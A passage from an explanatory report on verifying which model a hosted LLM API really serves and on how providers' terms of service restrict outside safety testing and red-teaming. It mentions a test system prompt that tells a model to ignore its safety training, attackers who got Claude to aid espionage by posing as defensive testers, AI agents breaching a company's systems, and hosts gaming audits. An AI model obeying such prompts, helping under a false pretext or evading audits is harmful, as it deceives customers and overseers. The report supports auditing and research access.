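In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's. They had set the test's false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect less than one false alarm across the 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

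Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a difference does not necessarily make the answers worse. On programming problems, endpoints with a larger MMD tended to differ more in accuracy, though the relationship was moderate.

The test also could not show why an endpoint differed. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the distribution of answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together AI quantized models. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is one of Together AI's founders. The researchers did not share their work with any of the hosts before publication.

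### A test based on ranks

A host might notice an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times, and answer those requests with the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the host only once. They use ordinary prompts from real conversations and generate 100 answers to each on their own copy of the genuine model.

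They score every answer by how improbable its tokens are under the reference model. At each point in the answer, the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. They then find where the host's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its position is 0.30.

If Quayside runs Heron unchanged, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should have positions above 0.9. If 40 do, Quayside is probably running something else. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the whole set of positions departs from an even spread.

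Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Both averaged less than 0.1 against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training, averaging at least about 0.86.

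The rank test also avoided a false alarm that the MMD test raised. Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. The MMD test, which compared the answers position by position, flagged the endpoint in every trial. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged it in only 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%.

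The rank test still requires a private copy of the model, and Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a host that knew how the test worked. Such a host could use the genuine model to answer prompts likely to produce unusual scores.

### Quantization and mixed substitution

A host can cut costs without replacing the model entirely, by quantizing its weights or sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect these changes.

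Asking a model to identify itself was of little use. At best the answer included the model's family and developer, but not its size or precision, and a line in the system prompt could change the name given. Programs trained to recognise different models' writing did no better than guessing at telling a quantized model from the original. Benchmark scores were also too close to help much. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at its original precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

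A substitute model was harder to detect when its answers were mixed with the original's. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version and the rest from the original, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%. That was also its false-alarm rate, so it flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the original model alone. A customer may not mind a change this small, since most answers still come from the original model, but the hospital would still have to check whether the summaries gave the right doses, because an average can conceal rare, serious errors.

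Comparing answers word for word doesn't reliably show which model a service is running. Even when Cai and colleagues set each service to always choose the most probable token, none of its answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those from their own copy of the model, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Log probabilities were much more informative and could reveal quantization, but they also varied between machines, and many hosts don't provide them.

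Honest hosts make the statistics even harder because they use different default prompts, repetition penalties and temperatures. (Temperature controls how often a service picks less probable tokens.) In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted the MMD and rank tests to tolerate such variation. Limited to 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that answered 10% of requests with another model.

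TokenRhythm's method assumes that a different setting shifts all 200 answers a little, while substituting another model for 10% of them leaves about 180 normal answers and 20 odd ones. The auditor uses its own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is, finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The auditor flags the host if there are more of these than honest settings would explain.

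This method gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits at any of 26 supposedly honest endpoints. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, for less than $0.16 in API charges per audit. But it never detected 10% substitution by the older Qwen3.6-27B when that model's answers came from its developer's platform and the auditor used the default settings. It detected the substitution 69% of the time when the answers came from another company's copy of the model.

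TokenRhythm classified endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short test of their settings, but these could not establish with certainty which weights the endpoints ran. It also counted 8-bit weights as legitimate, so a customer who objects to quantization would need a different test.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish two Qwen3-235B endpoints with different declared precisions, but they also belonged to different companies, so precision may have had little to do with the difference. To isolate the effect of precision, a researcher would need the same host to run the model at both precisions.

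### Secure hardware

A host can provide stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the host cannot read or change. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside by its hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

The software can also check the hash of the weights. The hospital could calculate the hash of the Heron files it downloaded from Northfield and compare it with Quayside's. Customers of a closed model have no published files to compare, but they could confirm that the same name always referred to the same weights, which would solve an important part of the versioning problem.

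The protection has a fairly small effect on speed. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output per second by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. The larger obstacle is that hosts have to choose to offer it. They also need to publish the program that runs the model so that outsiders can check what it does.

Attestation can show that Quayside loaded the right weights, but not that the summaries are accurate or that the published software has no bugs. It also doesn't cover a system prompt or filter that a chat app applies before the request reaches the protected machine. If the hospital uses a router, it would need to check that each request goes to an attested machine. The hospital would still have to trust the company that made the chip.

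Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that they take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. The paper instead proposes that the host commit to a compact record of the model's internal activity for each answer, before it knows which records an auditor will inspect. A host could still answer with a substitute model and run the genuine one only to produce the records. But in the paper's test, producing the records took about as long as serving the genuine model, to within about 3%, so the host would save almost no time.

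### Detecting a change without the weights

Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, but they can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can show that the service has changed, though not whether it ran the advertised model to begin with.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average them over many requests. They then calculate how far each token's average moved between two periods and take the mean of those differences. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, the result is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16. They use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain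 a difference this large.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The researchers tracked 189 live endpoints from 10 companies for more than four months. They had no independent record of when the services changed, so they counted only large, abrupt shifts. In the example above, this would raise the threshold from 0.16 to 1.0. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints hosted such models, so rates are a fairer comparison than totals. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure count as closed and the rest as open, there were about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for the open ones and about 0.3 for the closed ones.

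The researchers contacted some of the hosts. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The suspected changes could therefore have been anything from new weights to a software update. The method is also limited because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for log probabilities by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. With the temperature set to zero, the service should always choose the more probable token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation make it choose sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the service then gives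 the same reply every time.

To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short inputs three times each and keep the ones that get different replies. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then request three more replies to each whenever they check the service. If the ties were exact and nothing had changed, the three replies to a prompt would be identical a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

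Hourly checks with this method would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year, about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only text. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI recorded one of these changes in its public change log. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many weights.

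### Unofficial resellers

Some companies and individuals resell access to closed models without permission, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals whose identity could not be verified, and four had shut down before the researchers finished writing.

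Researchers tested three of the services in depth, covering eight models at each. They used a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the program was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged only 3% of cases where the model was the one claimed, so its errors probably don't account for most of the 11 mismatches.

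The program is less reliable at naming the substitute. It matched an endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o and one sold as GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, though a reseller would have little reason to supply the more expensive model. It also matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which a model of that size could hardly do. They may have been running a model outside the program's collection.

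A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good answers either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check but scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have been running the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

The researchers describe three pricing patterns among the mismatched endpoints. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently supplying Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same reseller charged the official GPT-5 price for a model it sold as GPT-5. Another added 9% to the price of GPT-4o mini, but the endpoint's answers resembled those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. More expensive endpoints were not reliably more accurate, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a relationship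 between price and accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues call a claim deceptive when a reseller sells an endpoint under one model's name but the endpoint's fingerprint matches a different model. They don't conclude that the reseller meant to deceive anyone. The reseller's own supplier might have deceived it.

### Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to test hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model. Many of the problems came from incorrect sampling settings, but Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts.

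The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature |
| OCRBench | Whether the model can read text in images; takes five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares varied images correctly |
| AIME 2025 | Whether long answers to mathematics problems expose memory bugs or damage from quantization |
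| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format |
| SWE-Bench | Whether the model can complete full programming tasks |

A host must pass the first check before the others begin. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version of the tool check, which sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own API and compares the results. The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot has published the code for every check except SWE-Bench, which depends on other software.

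The verifier can find faults that affect customers, but it doesn't prove which weights a host is running. A modified model could pass if it performed well enough. Because the questions are public, a dishonest host could also recognise them and send them to a better model. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of hosts, but its own Kimi API competes with them, so ideally an independent group would repeat the tests.

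Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. For a host that wants to run the model properly, this is probably more useful than a low score after launch.

### Fraud, cost saving and honest error

A failed test can have several causes. A host might knowingly sell one model under another's name, which is fraud. It might quantize a model or shorten its reasoning to save money, which could be acceptable if customers know. Or it might run the right weights incorrectly.

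An honest error in running a model can seriously affect its results. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models, describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the results of Moonshot's API with the published Kimi K2 weights. Across 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the engineer's copy made 218.

The model and vLLM were incompatible in three ways. For security reasons, vLLM discarded a setting it did not recognise, so the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply. It also converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template put the text of that list into the prompt. Finally, vLLM rejected some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the required format. After Moonshot corrected its published files, the number of successful tool calls rose more than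 fourfold.

Some errors remained because Moonshot's API has a safeguard that prevents the model from calling tools that the user has not offered. The safeguard is not part of the weights, and vLLM did not have it. A company that downloaded Kimi K2 and followed the instructions could therefore have done worse than Moonshot without changing the model or trying to save money. The MMD test might well have flagged the company's service, and a customer might have assumed fraud.

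Saving money and fraud can be hard to tell apart. Together AI told customers that it quantized models. It also disclosed the Mistral replacement in its change log, although customers who didn't read the log may not have known about it. A host that quantized or replaced a model while telling customers that it was running the original would be deceiving them, even if they never noticed a difference.

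If Quayside's answers failed a test, the hospital should first check that its own copy used the same prompt, template and sampling settings. It could then send Quayside the failed examples and ask which checkpoint and precision it used. If Quayside found a template error and passed after correcting it, the cause was probably an honest mistake. If its answers closely matched a cheaper model's, the hospital would have good reason to be suspicious, but it would need Quayside's internal records to find out who made the change and whether they knew that customers were still paying for Heron.

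## How terms of service limit outside scrutiny

The hospital has to accept Quayside's terms before it can test the service, and these may prohibit some of the tests. Checking whether summaries of old letters are accurate would rarely cause trouble, but Quayside could close the hospital's account for trying to get past a filter or using a program to collect answers from a chat app. A regulator may have legal powers to demand access, but a hospital or university can usually do only what the contract permits.

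### The rules of four operators

The table below compares the rules that individual users accept at four operators. Three columns come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026). The fourth comes from the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and the consumer version of the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

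| | OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | Google, 30 July 2026 | SpaceXSI, 14 August and 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned, unless the law protects it | Banned, unless the law protects it | Banned if the aim is to extract proprietary information, unless the law allows it | Banned, unless the law protects it |
| Bypassing safeguards | Banned, including "safety mitigations" | Banned, including "protective measures" | Banned, except in Google's own "safety and bug testing programs" | Banned without "official written consent" or a place on an official red team |
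| Automated collection | No automatic extraction of data or outputs | No scraping; no bots without an API key or explicit permission | No automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions | No scraping of inputs or outputs; no unauthorised bots |
| Competing models | No using outputs to develop them | No using the service to develop competing products or train AI models | No using AI outputs to develop machine learning models | No using the service or outputs to develop competing models or products |
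| Publishing benchmarks | No specific ban | No specific ban, but a clause on "reputational harms" | No general ban; separate rules for some previews | No specific ban |
| Closing accounts | For a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm; users can appeal | "At any time without notice"; users can appeal | For serious or repeated breaches, legal duties or harm; usually with notice and a reason; users can appeal | "Without notice", at the company's sole discretion; users can appeal by email |

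Testing how well a safeguard works requires trying to get around it, which all four operators prohibit. Google and SpaceXSI specifically ban jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model gives an answer it would normally refuse. Both make exceptions only for testing they have approved, so a researcher who expects to publish an unflattering result needs the company's permission first.

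The limits on automation matter most for chat apps. Wang and colleagues found that API scores are a poor substitute for app scores, so evaluators have good reason to run large tests in the apps. But under OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, they might have to enter every question by hand.

Rules against copying a service can also cover research that does not compete with it. Suppose a university trained a small classifier to recognise evasive answers, using answers from Gemini as examples. The university could breach Google's rule against developing machine learning models from AI outputs, even though nobody would use the classifier instead of Gemini.

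None of the four generally bans publishing benchmark results in these documents, although an older version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, since replaced, prohibited tools that benchmark the service. Narrower limits remain, such as in Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, which prohibit customers from showing outputs to third parties without permission. Google exempts a list of models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. For a product that isn't exempt, an evaluator could perhaps publish a score, but readers couldn't see the answers to check the grading.

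Anthropic also prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a study showing that Claude gives dangerous medical advice. Researchers have reason to worry about the clause, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has closed anyone's account for criticism.

### Terms for businesses and API users

Many evaluators use an API under separate business terms, which permit automated requests but keep most of the other restrictions. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bans reverse engineering, bypassing safety mitigations and, with some exceptions, using outputs to develop competing models. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained similar bans. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from building competing products and from reverse engineering or duplicating the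 service. Customers who access Claude through AWS face the same restrictions, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies the same wording.

Business customers get somewhat better treatment when problems arise. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn a customer before a suspension. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) normally gives a customer at least two business days to fix a problem, though the company can act immediately over urgent risks or repeated violations.

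SpaceXSI also requires business customers to hold their own users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. If Quayside sold the hospital a product built on Grok, the hospital would face much the same restrictions as Quayside, perhaps without ever seeing SpaceXSI's terms.

### How a clause becomes a limit

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether each suspension was fair.

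The safe harbour paper describes one case, in which the artist Reid Southen worked with Gary Marcus to investigate what the two called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The description is partly first-hand, since Southen is one of the 23 people who wrote the paper.

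An operator may close a researcher's account because the researcher's prompts are the same ones an attacker would send. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its safety protections, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A reviewer who sees only the prompts may not know that a university ethics board approved them.

Although people fear lawsuits over such terms, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that no model creator had tried to enforce them through financial penalties or court orders, though some accounts had been suspended. They doubt that many of the terms would be enforceable, partly because copyright probably does not protect most model weights or outputs.

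Companies have still made threats. In its 2023 terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times' copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, not suing an academic, but a cautious university lawyer would take the argument into account.

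The contracts also leave the possible cost unclear. OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a university that had spent $500 would be liable for at most $500. But the limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a researcher who bypasses a filter does so on purpose. The university could not be sure in advance how an arbitrator would treat the researcher's good intentions.

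Identity checks make it harder to return after a suspension or to test a service anonymously. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID before using certain models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*. The checks help OpenAI keep out banned users, but also recognise auditors who want to see how it treats ordinary customers.

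Operators can also withhold part of what a model writes. When OpenAI launched its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. OpenAI emailed some users who asked the model about its reasoning and threatened to remove their access, according to Ars Technica's *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model* (2024). An evaluator who sees only a summary can't check whether the model considered cheating on a test and left that out of its answer.

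A safeguard tester's prompts may also end up in the provider's training data. Anthropic lets individual users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but it still trains on conversations flagged for safety review, and attempts to bypass a safeguard are especially likely to be flagged. If the next Claude model resists those attempts, the tester won't know whether its safeguards have improved generally or it has only learned to resist those particular prompts.

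The last limit is researchers' own caution. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that researchers often wait to see what happens to the first people who try something. Some choose less sensitive problems or share their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from people who went ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone the terms discouraged altogether. They show that caution affects research, but nobody has measured how many studies it has prevented.

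### Downloaded models

A university that has downloaded Heron can use its copy without Northfield's continuing permission, and it has no account for Northfield to close. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason Meta's Llama models are popular among researchers who test safeguards. The drawback is that researchers may study the model they can test safely instead of the service most people use.

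A model's licence still binds people who download it. Under Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, users could lose the right to use the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. An artist who downloaded Llama 2 to gather evidence for a copyright case might therefore have had to stop using it, although the files would still have worked.

Some licences also impose a hosted service's rules. The licence for Grok 2, a model whose weights xAI published, is "revocable", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences. It permits research and non-commercial use, but commercial users must follow the company's acceptable use policy, including its rule on respecting guardrails. A university could therefore test Grok 2's safeguards freely, while a firm that sells such tests might need SpaceXSI's consent even to run them on its own computers.

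SpaceXSI could withdraw permission to use Grok 2, but it would struggle to enforce the withdrawal, especially if Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright. For most researchers, a downloaded model's licence is a much smaller obstacle than a hosted model's terms of service.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to voluntarily offer a legal safe harbour and a technical safe harbour to researchers who test their services in good faith. Both would cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits, so researchers could test for hate speech or dangerous advice as well as ordinary security flaws.

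In the legal half, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It agrees to treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and not to use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. It also waives any terms of service that conflict with the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will say that the work was done in good faith.

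In the technical half, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It reinstates any account it closes by mistake and offers a transparent appeals process. It also runs an access programme with independently reviewed applications, and it may not reject research merely because the results could hurt its interests.

Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. If a company promised only not to sue, it could still end a study by closing the researcher's account. Protecting only the account might leave the researcher afraid of a lawsuit.

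In return, researchers would have to test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, after which they could publish them. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, report the problem and delete all copies.

The proposal could not protect anyone from criminal charges. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images, even to test whether a service will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance or, where appropriate, create legal protections.

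Longpre and colleagues based their safe harbour proposal partly on a review of seven companies' policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change, because a safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company can decide afterwards that it does not apply.

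### What has been adopted since

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and, before publication, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Longpre and colleagues found no sign of an appeals process at Google or Anthropic in 2024, but both companies' terms now mention one.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report flaws, have expanded from software to model behaviour. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. The programme was initially invitation-only. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

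In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for an AI bug bounty but did not give it to Anthropic. Bounties give testers permission and money, but the company chooses what they test, and a non-disclosure agreement may keep the public from learning the results.

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive conflicting terms. These commitments closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company controls, and a promise not to sue doesn't in itself stop the company from closing a researcher's account.

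*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, extends their proposal to flaw reporting. It calls for a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also recommends disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected company.

The shared centre would be especially useful for models with many hosts. Suppose the hospital finds that Quayside's Heron leaves out drug allergies when a letter is long. If the fault is in the weights, Northfield and every other host need to know. If Quayside is cutting off long letters, only Quayside can fix it. The hospital may not know which is true, but a coordinator could send the report to both companies at once.

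In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It recognised the value of the research but concluded that most obstacles came from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not remove. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research on software, but it was not written for studies of bias or harmful advice.

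The Copyright Office seems right about account closures, since OpenAI could have closed the account of someone who tested ChatGPT for bias even with the exemption. But the exemption would have removed one possible legal claim, which might have reassured some universities.

### The operators' case

Operators have good reason to be suspicious of people who call themselves researchers. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that attackers had persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. An operator that accepted such claims without checking them would give attackers an easy pretext.

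Rivals also copy models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but the reported scale helps explain why operators limit automated collection and hide reasoning text.

Operators may also act before anyone has broken a rule. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to the programming tool Cursor on 12 November, saying it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. Cursor's customers had 76 days' notice, but a researcher may get none under some of the consumer terms.

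However, strict terms do not reliably prevent misuse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how people kept using Grok to create sexualised images of women without their consent, although xAI had said it would suspend them. The company's August 2026 policy explicitly bans undressing real people in images. The ban gives SpaceXSI grounds to act. Outsiders need to test Grok to find out whether the ban works, but they may need SpaceXSI's consent.

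One way to handle false claims of research is to judge people by what they did. The 2024 proposal would protect researchers only if they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules and could show this later, so attackers would gain no legal protection by lying. But denying someone protection does not undo the harm if a service has already given them instructions for a weapon, so operators would still need to block the most dangerous answers, whoever asked.

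Reviewing accounts after closure also produces mistakes. Suppose Northfield closes the accounts of people who tried to bypass its filters. Twenty researchers appeal, and so do 100 people pretending to be researchers. If the reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly, they reinstate 19 researchers and 5 impostors. About one in five of the reinstated accounts would then belong to an impostor, which Northfield might reasonably consider too many for a service with dangerous abilities.

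Checking researchers in advance should reduce this problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve researchers and give them API keys that the operator can trace. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. A similar arrangement already existed for Meta's social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

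Advance approval works well for a university laboratory but less well for an independent artist like Southen. Companies might also approve only a few friendly organisations. With a traceable key, the operator can identify a tester's requests and could give them better treatment, just as a dishonest host might serve an auditor the genuine model. Approved access is useful for dangerous tests, but auditors still need ordinary accounts to find out what ordinary customers get.

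A safe harbour can protect evaluation without permitting anyone to train a competing model, but copying is harder to separate from research in practice. The number of requests does not clearly distinguish them. The 16 million exchanges by copiers that Anthropic reported average fewer than 700 per account, while the hospital's modest test of Quayside needed 2,000 answers. A per-account limit low enough to stop the typical copying account would also stop the hospital. Operators would do better to look for groups of accounts acting together and let known evaluators ask for a higher limit.

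### Negotiated access

Some evaluators avoid the standard terms by negotiating their own agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get access similar to its employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand how models work.

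| | Ordinary customer | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anyone who can open an account may test, within the terms | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement |
| What the evaluator sees | Answers and published documents | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| Control over publication | Usually no advance review, but the operator may close the account | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

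With this access, an embedded evaluator might be able to check things that no customer can check from outside, such as whether a company's internal tests match its system card or whether staff followed their own procedures before a launch. The METR arrangement is not Anthropic's usual practice, since the company gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff resemble those examiners more in what they can see than in their independence. Anthropic chose METR and could decide not to continue, whereas a bank examiner's access comes from the law, and the bank can't choose the examiner or end the arrangement.

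The publication rules matter as much as the access. Anthropic cannot veto publication, which is a strong protection if its redactions are narrow. A report could state how many passages the company removed and give a general reason for each, so readers could tell whether a redaction hid a password or a test result. OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse.

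METR works with both companies, which should help it compare them but also leaves much of the deepest scrutiny to one organisation. These agreements supplement ordinary testing but can't replace it. Four organisations are unlikely to notice every problem that matters to a hospital in Luxembourg or a Zulu speaker in South Africa, and people there may have only a standard account.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

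In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

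Both statements could be true, because a company writes its own bounty rules and can exclude systems or methods that security researchers elsewhere consider acceptable. Cathedral's test also differed greatly from most of the research that terms of service discourage. Someone who asks Claude 100 harmful questions from a personal account sees only Claude's answers, while Cathedral reached information about Anthropic's staff and customers. A company can reasonably set stricter rules for tests that could expose such information than for tests that only question the model.

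The duties in the 2024 proposal would make the disagreement easier to settle. A reviewer could ask whether the rules covered the systems that Cathedral entered, whether it stopped when it found other people's data, and how soon it reported the problem and deleted its copies. The reviewer should be able to answer most of these questions from the two companies' logs. The reviewer would need to be independent, because Anthropic has an interest in playing down the intrusion and Cathedral has an interest in making it sound serious.

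## How the law divides duties between models and systems

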